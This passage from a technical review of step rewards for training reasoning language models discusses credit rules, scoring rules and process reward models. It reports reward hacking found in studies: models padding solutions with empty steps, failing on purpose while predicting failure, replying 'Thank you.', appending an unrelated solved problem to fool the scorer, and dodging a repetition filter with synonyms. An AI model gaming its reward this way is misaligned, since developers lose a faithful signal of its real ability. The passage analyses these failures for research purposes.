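When each gain is divided by the standard deviation across attempts at that turn, gains and losses no longer cancel. If σₜ is the standard deviation at turn t, the probability after that turn is added to the undiscounted total with weight 1/σₜ and subtracted with weight 1/σₜ₊₁. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 at turn 1 and 0.3 at turn 2. An agent that raises the probability by 0.1 and then loses it again has made no progress, but its rescaled gains are +1 and −0.33, which total +0.67. A loss of 0.1 followed by a recovery totals −0.67.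 The same rise therefore adds more to the total at turns where the attempts usually differ little.

The method also divides each turn's accumulated credit by the square root of the number of remaining search turns, to keep early and late turns on a similar scale, and adds the normalized outcome reward to every turn. It lets the policy change more in response to turns with large gains. On seven question-answering benchmarks with three starting models, Chen and colleagues report average improvements over existing methods of 1.75 points on questions that require several facts and 1.69 on simpler ones. These results compare whole methods, so they don't measure how much the agents exploited the uneven weights.

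### Dividing the outcome reward among segments

A developer can divide the outcome reward among the steps instead of adding step rewards. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each segment's update by a weight based on how much the segment raised the probability of a reference answer and of a written reference solution. The model being trained supplies these probabilities, so the method doesn't need extra completions.

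If the weights add up to 1, the segments together receive exactly the original reward. Ielanskyi and colleagues cite a theorem from an earlier method, RUDDER, that redistributing the reward this way doesn't change the best policy. In their main experiment, however, they scaled the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which means the weights themselves add up to 1 only if none is negative.

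In the dice problem, using changes in the chance of success as a stand-in for the two probabilities, the direct solution has changes of 0, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. After scaling, its weights add up to 1. A solution that makes the slip and corrects it has changes of 0, 0.10, −0.65, 0.90 and 0.05. These also sum to 0.40, but their absolute values add up to 1.70, so the scaled weights add up to only 0.24. Both solutions are right, but the corrected one receives about a quarter of the direct one's reward. Rewarding only gains would instead favor the corrected solution.

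Negative weights can also make training reinforce the step that caused a solution to fail. If GRPO gives the failed solution a negative multiplier, a negative weight on that step makes their product positive, so the step becomes more likely.

Shares that sum to 1 wouldn't be enough anyway, because each segment is trained only on its own share. RUDDER addresses this by aiming for a redistribution in which the expected future reward is always zero, so that each step's share contains all the credit it deserves. This requires accurate values for every state. *RREDCoT* approximates them from the reference solution, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be badly wrong when a problem has several very different solutions.

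*RREDCoT* trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and compared its method with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The method did better on four. Its accuracy was 90.8% against GRPO's 85.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but 58.3% against 60.0% on the 2025 examination. Each examination has 30 questions, so each gap is fewer than two questions. The method took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation to train as GRPO.

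### Measuring gains with a frozen model

IGPO and A2TGPO measure progress with the model being trained. Within one round, the same copy of the model can score every state, so the gains still cancel between turns. But over many rounds, the model can learn to write text that raises its own confidence. Exact shaping would subtract any reward for this at the end, but these methods don't.

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, uses a frozen copy of the starting model instead. The agent answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark where an answer usually depends on facts from more than one document. It chooses documents from a fixed collection, and each reading turn earns the increase in

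log p(true answer | question, documents read so far),

where p comes from the frozen copy. Dou gives three reasons for this choice: the reward doesn't drift as the agent learns, training already uses the frozen copy for another purpose, and the measurements are reproducible. The formula has a further advantage. It includes the documents but not the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can't raise the reward by writing persuasive text. It can only do so by choosing different documents.

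Freezing the model doesn't restore the guarantee. The agent keeps the reward for its gains, and training credits each reading turn only with the gain from that turn, so reading the first of two necessary documents may earn nothing. A frozen model may also be unable to use evidence that the trained agent has learned to use.

The choice of a logarithm matters more when gains don't cancel. With a logarithm, raising the probability of the true answer from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 2.303, the same as raising it from 0.1 to 1. IGPO rewards the change in the probability itself, so its rewards would be 0.009 and 0.9. Dou reports gains from −17 to +29, while the reward for the final answer was at most 1, so *CIGPO* normalizes the two separately and raises the weight on the gains from 0.1 to 0.3 during training.

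Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The starting model scored 0.252. With GRPO alone, it reached 0.430 after 50 steps, but by step 150 every response broke the required format. All attempts then received the same penalty of −2, so subtracting the group average gave zero for each one and the model had nothing to learn from. With *CIGPO*, the model kept improving and scored 0.518 at step 200.

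The reading rewards helped by distinguishing between attempts even when all the final answers failed, which doesn't require preserving outcome incentives. Having only two attempts in each group probably made the collapse more likely. A possible side effect appeared between steps 100 and 200, when F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.518 but the share of answers that matched exactly fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. Dou suggests that the model was finding more partly right answers and fewer exact ones as a result. The experiment didn't include a version that measured gains with the model being trained, so it can't show how much the frozen copy contributed.

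## Estimating a fixed answer and changing the chance of success

A model working on the dice problem can estimate two probabilities. One is the probability that the answer is 1/6. The answer was settled before the model started, so the model's steps can improve the estimate but can't change the answer. The other is the probability that the model will get the answer right, which depends on what it does next. If it miscounts, its actual chance of success falls.

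Market scoring rules are designed for estimating a fixed answer, while most step rewards for reasoning use the chance of success, which the reasoner can change. This matters because improvement payments add up to s(p_T, y) − s(p₀, y), and the opening score s(p₀, y) is a constant only if the reasoner can't affect the outcome y.

Suppose y is the model's own success and the opening estimate is 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, a model that makes sure it succeeds and reports 1 receives a reward of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105. If it instead fails on purpose and reports 0, it receives ln(1/0.1) = 2.303, so it has an incentive to make the opening estimate wrong.

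### Forecasters who can change the event

A neutral opening estimate of 0.5 removes that incentive, but another remains because scoring rules give higher expected scores for more predictable events. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.693 for an event with a 50% chance, −0.325 for one with a 90% chance and 0 for a certain one. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem usually can't guarantee success, but it can easily raise its expected score to 0 by failing on purpose and predicting that it will fail.

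Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, studied a market whose traders help decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each have a private clue about how to vote. Alice trades first, Bob may trade second, and then each votes 0 or 1. The market pays according to the average vote. Once Alice has raised the estimate above 0.5, she does best to vote 1, whatever her clue indicated.

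Under the logarithmic rule, if Alice raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, Bob can do no better than to raise it to 1 and vote 1 as well. Alice then earns 0.470 and Bob earns 0.223, for a total of 0.693, the most the operator can lose. If she raised it above 0.8, Bob would earn more by returning it to 0.5 and voting 0. So when Bob is likely to trade, Alice chooses either 0.8 or 0.2, which reveals little of what she knows. The model assumes that Bob votes honestly if he stays out of the market, and Alice's report is a real estimate of the average vote only if he is likely enough to stay out.

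A forecast can also change an event without any vote. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, some customers react to it, and the chance of a run becomes

0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

The honest forecast is 0.7, because publishing it leaves the chance of success at 0.7. Its expected Brier score is −0.210. Publishing 0.8 raises the chance to 0.725 and the expected score to −0.205. The forecast is now wrong by 0.075, but the run has become more predictable, which raises the expected score by more than the error lowers it.

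Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast like 0.7 a *fixed point* because the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast's error is at most the strength of the influence (here 0.25) times the forecast's distance from one half (here 0.3), and the example reaches that limit. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

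For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct other scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, but these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. If changing the forecast by one percentage point can change the event's chance by as much, and the error must stay below 0.01, the rule penalizes the same small mistake over 100,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee rewards accuracy unevenly in this way, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

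Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.8, observes that the chance is 0.725, and publishes 0.725 next time. The chance is then 0.706, and the forecasts approach 0.7. Each forecast is the best one for a chance that the forecaster treats as fixed. Reinforcement learning works differently if the event happens after the report, because the reward then reflects the report's effect on the event.

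### Paying forecasters to compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, this chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90% chance of death without care and a 20% chance with it, the hospital provides care and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.500. If the forecaster falsely claims that care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the hospital withholds care and the expected score rises to −0.325. The hospital never tests the false claim because it scores only the forecast for the choice it makes.

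Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with their own score minus the others' average score. The hospital then picks the option that received the best forecast from any of them. Suppose both forecasters say that 95% of patients would die with extra care. If one of them changes this to the honest 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the expected scores are −0.500 for the honest forecaster and −2.407 for the other. The honest forecaster's expected reward is the difference, 1.906, so either forecaster would gain by abandoning the shared lie.

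Making the event more predictable no longer benefits a forecaster, since it raises both scores equally when both forecasts are honest. Subtracting the competitor's score resembles rewarding improvement on an opening estimate, but a forecaster can gain by improving on a poor opening estimate and has nothing to gain against a competitor who knows as much as they do. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker makes the choice they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can provide that guarantee.

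The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training signal included each forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, as the networks learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions. With competition, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

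### Combining right answers with honest confidence

A model that forecasts its own success needs an incentive not to fail on purpose. Rewarding correct answers is the obvious choice, but whether that is enough depends on how the forecasts are scored.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then a confidence q, the stated probability that the answer is right. The reward is

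R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a correctness reward plus the Brier score. If an answer has a chance c of being right, the best confidence is q = c, and the expected reward is

c − c(1 − c) = c².

With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, it is

c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Correctness plus Brier score |
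|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.149 | 0.0025 |
| 27% | −0.313 | 0.073 |
| 50% | −0.193 | 0.250 |
| 65% | 0.003 | 0.423 |
| 90% | 0.575 | 0.810 |

With the Brier score, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns a higher expected reward. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns more than one with a 50% chance, and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more than any honest attempt whose chance of being right is below about 65%.

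This happens because a right answer can receive a larger penalty than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.05, the logarithmic penalty is 3.00 if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. Being right therefore adds 2.94 to the penalty but earns a correctness reward of only 1. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty is never more than 1. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score avoids this problem if the correctness reward is at least as large as the greatest extra penalty. No finite reward is large enough for the logarithmic score, although a larger one confines the problem to less likely answers. With a correctness reward of 5, the expected reward falls as the chance of success rises only when that chance is below 0.7%.

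One experiment tested whether a model would exploit this, using a task with a lot of unavoidable uncertainty. The model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong. Trained with the logarithmic score, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its calibration was perfect because it correctly predicted that it would fail. With the Brier score, the same model reached 34.4% accuracy, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 0.02 on average.

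The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, the benchmark of questions that need several facts. With the logarithmic score, accuracy was 59.5% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07. With the Brier score, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap was 0.03. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 63.0% and the gap was 0.37. The Brier score therefore made the model's confidence far more reliable than the correctness reward did, while accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points lower. The flaw in the logarithmic score did limited damage on this task, where the model often had a good chance of being right.

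Removing the correctness reward was much worse. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they instead applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, where the model analyzes its uncertainty and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The answer is already fixed when the model writes this text, so the assumption behind scoring rules holds again.

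The Brier score's guarantee does not extend to improvement payments. Suppose a developer pays for correctness plus the improvement in the Brier score from an opening estimate of 0.9. The expected total is then

c² − 0.8c + 0.81.

A sure failure earns 0.81, an answer with a 50% chance of success earns 0.66 on average, and an honest attempt beats failure only if its chance of success is above 80%. The opening score now depends on whether the model succeeds, so subtracting it changes the incentives. A developer can avoid this by using the chance of success as the potential, instead of the score of a forecast about it. That chance depends only on the text so far and the policy that would finish the solution.

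### Progress under a prover policy

*Rewarding Progress* uses this chance. Setlur and colleagues choose a second policy, the *prover policy* μ, and ask how likely it would be to reach the right answer if it took over the solution. If V^μ(x) is this probability when the text so far is x, the progress made by step t is the prover's *advantage*,

Aₜ^μ = V^μ(xₜ) − V^μ(xₜ₋₁).

After the last step the prover has nothing left to do, so V^μ(x_T) is simply the outcome reward R. The progress of all the steps therefore adds up to

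R − V^μ(x₀),

which is the outcome minus a constant, however good or bad the prover is. Adding α times this sum to the outcome reward, with α positive, multiplies the outcome's weight by 1 + α and leaves the best policies unchanged. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, state the general result that any policy's advantage can serve as an optimal step reward, while rewarding the levels can lead to worse policies.

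With full-return credit, the prover's estimates would act only as a baseline, so the choice of prover would hardly matter. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress alone, which is myopic credit, while still giving it full-return credit for the outcome. On average, the number that multiplies the update for step t is

V^π(xₜ) + αAₜ^μ,

where π is the model in training.

If the model is its own prover, subtracting the baseline V^π(xₜ₋₁) from this expression leaves (1 + α)Aₜ^π, which is the multiplier from ordinary outcome training scaled up by a constant factor. So the model learns the same thing on average as it would from outcomes alone, and only a different prover can change the direction of training.

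The same departure means the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 50% chance of success and doesn't change the prover's chance, while another leaves the model with a 30% chance but raises the prover's by 0.1. With α = 5, the value used for the smaller of the two models in the reinforcement learning experiments, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.8. Training therefore favors the second step, even though the model is less likely to succeed after it.

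Rewarding the prover's level instead of its progress caused a more obvious failure. The model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then often gave a wrong answer. A strong prover can solve the problem after this step, so the step earned a high reward despite making no progress. With myopic credit, the level and the progress differ only by a baseline, so in theory they give the same average update. In practice, training sampled only a few of the possible steps, reinforced the restatement whenever it appeared, and never found the better solutions.

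### Which provers are informative

A very strong prover can finish correctly from almost any position, even one with a mistake in it, and a very weak prover fails from almost any position. In both cases the prover's chance of success barely changes from step to step, so progress is close to zero and training relies on the outcome reward.

Setlur and colleagues get provers of intermediate strength by letting a model try K times and counting the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability v, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴷ. If the model succeeds 10% of the time from one possible next step and 30% of the time from another, the chances that at least one of K attempts succeeds are 1 − 0.9ᴷ and 1 − 0.7ᴷ.

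| Attempts allowed | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.760 | 0.416 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.034 |

Four attempts separate the steps twice as clearly as one, and 32 attempts almost erase the difference.

Setlur and colleagues also try to prove which provers help. They consider the model's possible next steps and derive a lower bound on the improvement from one small update, with α = 1. The bound is proportional to the variance of the prover's progress plus the average product of the prover's progress and the model's own. A prover would then help if its progress differs clearly between the possible steps and doesn't conflict too much with the model's own progress.

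However, the proof has a sign error, and the bound fails in a simple case. Suppose two steps are equally likely. The first raises the model's chance of success by 0.1 and lowers the prover's by 0.2, and the second does the reverse. The bound is positive (0.04 − 0.02), so it predicts an improvement. But the combined signal is −0.1 for the first step and +0.1 for the second, so training favors the step that lowers the model's chance of success.

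The effect of a small update, calculated directly, is the variance of the *model's* progress plus the same average product. In the example this is 0.01 − 0.02, a decline. A prover therefore adds to the improvement only if its progress tends to be higher on the steps where the model's is higher, and it adds more when its progress differs more between steps. This still supports using the best of four attempts, since such a prover ranks the steps exactly as the model does and spreads them further apart. A prover weaker than the model can also help. But if the model has no chance of success after any of its possible steps, its progress is always zero, and so is the immediate benefit from any prover.

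### Training with process advantage verifiers

Running the prover many times after every step would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained *process advantage verifiers* (PAVs) to predict its progress. They first tested the idea on a small artificial task where they could calculate progress almost exactly, which avoided errors from the verifiers' predictions. A small network had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, with a reward only for the complete sequence. With a prover of moderate strength, it learned to do this every time within 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Weaker and stronger provers did not give this benefit.

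The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, first trained on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. With all three, beam search ranked partial solutions by a weighted sum of the model's predicted chance of success and the prover's progress. It was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than writing complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model (ORM), and it reached the same accuracy with between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover that took the best of four attempts worked better than one that took the best of two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

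The reinforcement learning experiments used only the two smaller models. Training with PAVs raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over training with an ORM, and reached the ORM's accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model also solved problems it had previously failed to solve in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, because a useful step can receive credit even in a solution that ends in a wrong answer.

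The sample count excludes the sampling needed to prepare the verifier. For each model, this preparation involved collecting more than 300,000 partial solutions and generating 20 completions from each to estimate its chance of success, or about 6 million completions. The whole reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 batches of 32.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having a different prover. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, this was close to its own starting point, where the theory predicts the same average update as outcome training. The two policies soon diverged, which could explain the gain. Another possible explanation is that a predicted change in the chance of success is a less noisy signal than a single right or wrong answer.

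Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested progress rewards on a task that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could not solve at all. They wrote their own version of the method because no official code was available. The model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, choosing among ten branches with ten points each. It never found a correct path, so it could not learn from outcome rewards.

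Progress rewards did not help either, even with provers built from models that solved 65% and 85% of these problems. About half of the steps had nonzero progress under the first prover and about 60% under the second, so the model received a signal. But its accuracy stayed at zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. The corrected calculation is consistent with this explanation, because moving toward positions from which a prover can succeed doesn't immediately help a model that fails from all of them.

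On a smaller graph with three branches of three points, where the model started with about 20% accuracy, progress rewards, outcome rewards and the other methods compared all worked. One of the other methods credits each step with the change in the model's own chance of success, estimated from fresh completions. It needed fewer updates than outcome rewards, as expected from a more accurate baseline, but each update took longer.

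Progress rewards had failed, but the model learned to solve the large graphs from outcome rewards alone when Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five points each, to the training problems. The easier graphs had to require the same skills as the large ones. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to check only two branches before answering, and with branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly, neither of which helped on the large graphs.

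## What happened when models were trained on learned step scores

Process advantage verifiers predict how much a step changes a prover's chance of success. Most process reward models (PRMs) instead predict whether each step is correct, and the simplest way to train a model with them is to add up their scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, that this can fail badly.

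Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, was trained to solve mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 5, and in some runs a PRM added a score between 0 and 1 for every step. The PRM was trained on hard labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the model always writes its most probable next token.

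| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| Right answers, plus an outcome reward model (ORM) | 30.57% |
| Right answers, plus summed PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Right answers, plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Right answers, plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Right answers, plus PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores was measured after the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell after that. The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference, probably because the training program already checked which answers were right.

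### Adding up scores rewards extra steps

Gao and colleagues give an example of output from the model trained on summed scores. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model began with five plausible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Many steps later, its steps consisted of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". The return was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a right answer.

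The PRM gave these last steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the scores were still positive, so every extra step added to the total. At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps add up to more than the reward for a right answer.

A perfect judge of correctness would not have prevented the padding, because true but irrelevant steps would still have earned full points. Summing the step scores creates the incentive to pad, and the scorer's errors only affect what the padding looks like.

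Two common remedies are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to divide the total by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both on solutions they had padded. Their penalty was too small to stop nonsense steps from raising the reward. Both remedies also gave a higher reward to a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times, presumably because that sentence had a high score.

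### Clip and Delta

*Clip* replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.13 earns −0.67. An extra step can now lower the total but never raise it.

*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step earns only the outcome reward. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The table compares Delta with exact shaping, which uses the same scores as potentials, a potential of 0.6 for the problem and no discounting. It leaves out the outcome reward.

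| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Return under Delta | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Shaping reward | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Return under shaping | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | |

Delta's differences have the opposite sign from those of shaping. Both telescope, but under shaping the sum from a given step onward depends only on the state before that step, while under Delta it is the step's own score, which the step can affect. Delta's total for the whole solution therefore includes the first step's score, 0.9.

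Delta therefore limits the reward without preserving outcome incentives. Suppose a model can open with a safe restatement that scores 0.98 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time, or with a bolder step that scores 0.60 and leads to a right answer 65% of the time. The safe opening earns 5 × 0.60 + 0.98 = 3.98 on average and the bolder one earns 3.85, so the less accurate policy earns more. Scores differ by at most 1 and a right answer earns 5, so the first score can outweigh an accuracy difference of at most 20 percentage points.

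In effect, Delta combines full-return credit for the outcome with myopic credit for the PRM's score. Under myopic credit, rewarding a step with the score or with the change in the score gives the same average update, so Delta trains the model much as if each step except the last were rewarded with the improvement in the PRM's score. Process advantage verifiers work the same way, with a prover's chance of success in place of the PRM's score.

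All the runs in the first table used the same kind of PRM, and changing the rule alone raised accuracy from 11% to about 31%, so the summation rule caused the collapse. The experiment can't show how much the PRM's errors lowered accuracy in the other runs, because none of them used a better PRM. The gains over training on right answers alone were small. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding PRM scores with Clip and Delta changed MATH accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 percentage points. When the models sampled each token instead of always choosing the most probable one, the gains were 0.41 to 1.84 points.

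### Judging a solution by its worst step

Results like these discouraged some developers from using PRMs in training. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on answers that a program could check, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. Other teams did use learned reward models, and Gao and colleagues name the Qwen2.5-Math models and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL as examples.

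Cheng and colleagues argue that the problem comes from summing the step scores. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The team's method, PURE, does the same in training. Every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the lowest score, and later steps have a return of zero. In practice, PURE approximates this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones.

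A nine-step solution that went wrong illustrates the difference between summing step scores and taking their minimum. The process reward model (PRM) can give negative scores. The first three steps analyzed the problem and scored well, but several of the calculations that followed contained errors. With summation, the first three steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all later steps have negative returns. Training therefore encourages the analysis and discourages the calculation. With an exact minimum, the first seven steps all have a return of −0.70 and the last two have a return of zero.

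Models trained on the sum of the step scores learned to analyze problems without solving them. In one response, the model listed trigonometric identities that might help and ended with an instruction to add up the results, but it never calculated anything. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum, training collapsed by training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score with the same PRM remained stable for more than 200 steps, so summing the scores caused the early collapse.

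The next table compares average accuracy on the five benchmarks after training on the minimum and after training on right answers alone. In the last column, the training program also checked the final answer for a tenth of the problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Right answers only | PRM only | PRM, plus right answers on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
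| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on right answers. The highest average accuracy, 53.3%, depends heavily on one benchmark of 40 questions, where that method scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% and 45.3% for the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement was spread more evenly across benchmarks. All these figures come from the best version of the model saved during training, so they don't reflect later collapses.

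Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so around training step 270, when it began replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the PRM's design, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

The minimum rule also contributed to the collapse. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, so even an accurate judge of correctness might not penalize it, and a solution with a single harmless step has a high minimum score. The reward did not require an answer. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems added that requirement and prevented the collapse without any change to the PRM.

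### Splitting and merging steps

Dividing by the number of steps removes the reward for padding a correct solution, but it creates other incentives. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that explains its judgment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, the reward was

0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

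where the verdict is 1 if the PRM judges the final answer right and 0 otherwise. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Rahman and colleagues give one problem as an example, where the solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270.

Extra steps raise this reward by making each error a smaller share of the total. One wrong step out of 19 leaves 94.7% of the steps correct, while one out of 39 leaves 97.4%. Splitting an error-free solution into more steps doesn't raise its reward, because every step is correct either way. A perfectly accurate PRM would leave this incentive in place, because it would still mark one step wrong in both the 19-step and 39-step versions.

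Another version had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. In this version, each step in a solution of K steps earned 1/K if the PRM judged it correct and −1/K if not. The training program subtracted the average step reward across all 16 attempts at the problem, divided by the standard deviation, and credited each step with the sum of the results from that step onward.

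Subtracting the average step reward favors attempts with fewer steps. Suppose one attempt has two steps, another has eight, and all ten steps are correct. Each attempt's rewards add up to 1, so the average step reward is 2/10 = 0.2. After the subtraction but before the division, the two-step attempt gets a total of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the eight-step attempt gets 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6. An attempt with fewer steps than average always gets a higher total than one with more, so the number of steps keeps falling until it reaches one. Rahman and colleagues explain that one step earns a full 1 while several steps earn diluted rewards, but this can't be the whole explanation, because eight rewards of 1/8 also add up to 1.

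Cheng and colleagues had found the same collapse with a baseline that subtracted an average once per step. Their training program split the output into steps at blank lines, and the model stopped writing blank lines. They fixed this by setting the baseline per token, so that the number of steps no longer affected the baseline.

A third version by Rahman and colleagues tried to correct how credit was assigned within each solution. It reinforced only the steps that the PRM judged correct in successful solutions, and penalized only those it judged wrong in failed ones. This version had the highest accuracy of the four reward rules they compared, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions grew longer throughout training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which missed most of the errors in very long solutions. The PRM's mistakes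 do seem to matter here, though the experiment did not include a more accurate PRM to confirm this.

### When the scorer is fooled

The clearest failure of a scorer in these experiments came when Rahman and colleagues trained models on the PRM's final score alone, without step rewards. At first they did not restrict the format of the solutions, and the models learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add and solve an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The PRM scored the added solution and gave the maximum reward.

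Two PRMs reached this maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and an ORM did so after about 400. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Each solution received only one reward, so summing or averaging rewards cannot have been the cause.

A format check that required a single final answer with nothing after it stopped this. With the check in place, training on the verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers. Training on the verdict did better even though the PRM had learned from majority votes among 16 automated checks of each step, without being given the correct answers.

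Rahman and colleagues used majority votes directly as a reward, by rewarding each solution for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 attempts. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 150 training steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Checking answers doesn't prevent every collapse either. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for both PRM scores and correct answers, giving the PRM twice its usual weight. At step 361, some long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and within five steps the model's accuracy had collapsed. The PRM had not learned to penalize repetition. The team then withheld the outcome reward from responses that a program identified as repetitive, but the model switched to near-synonyms that the program didn't detect.

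A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a PRM will work well in training. Developers often test PRMs on ProcessBench, which measures how well they find the first error in a solution. The PRM that rewarded "Thank you." had scored 57.5 on it, slightly above the previous best of 56.5. Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM that only labels steps and another that writes an explanation before labeling them. The first scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the model trained with it had lower average accuracy (44.1% against 47.4%). For this reason, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate PRMs by the policies they produce.

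### Step rewards that add up to an outcome score

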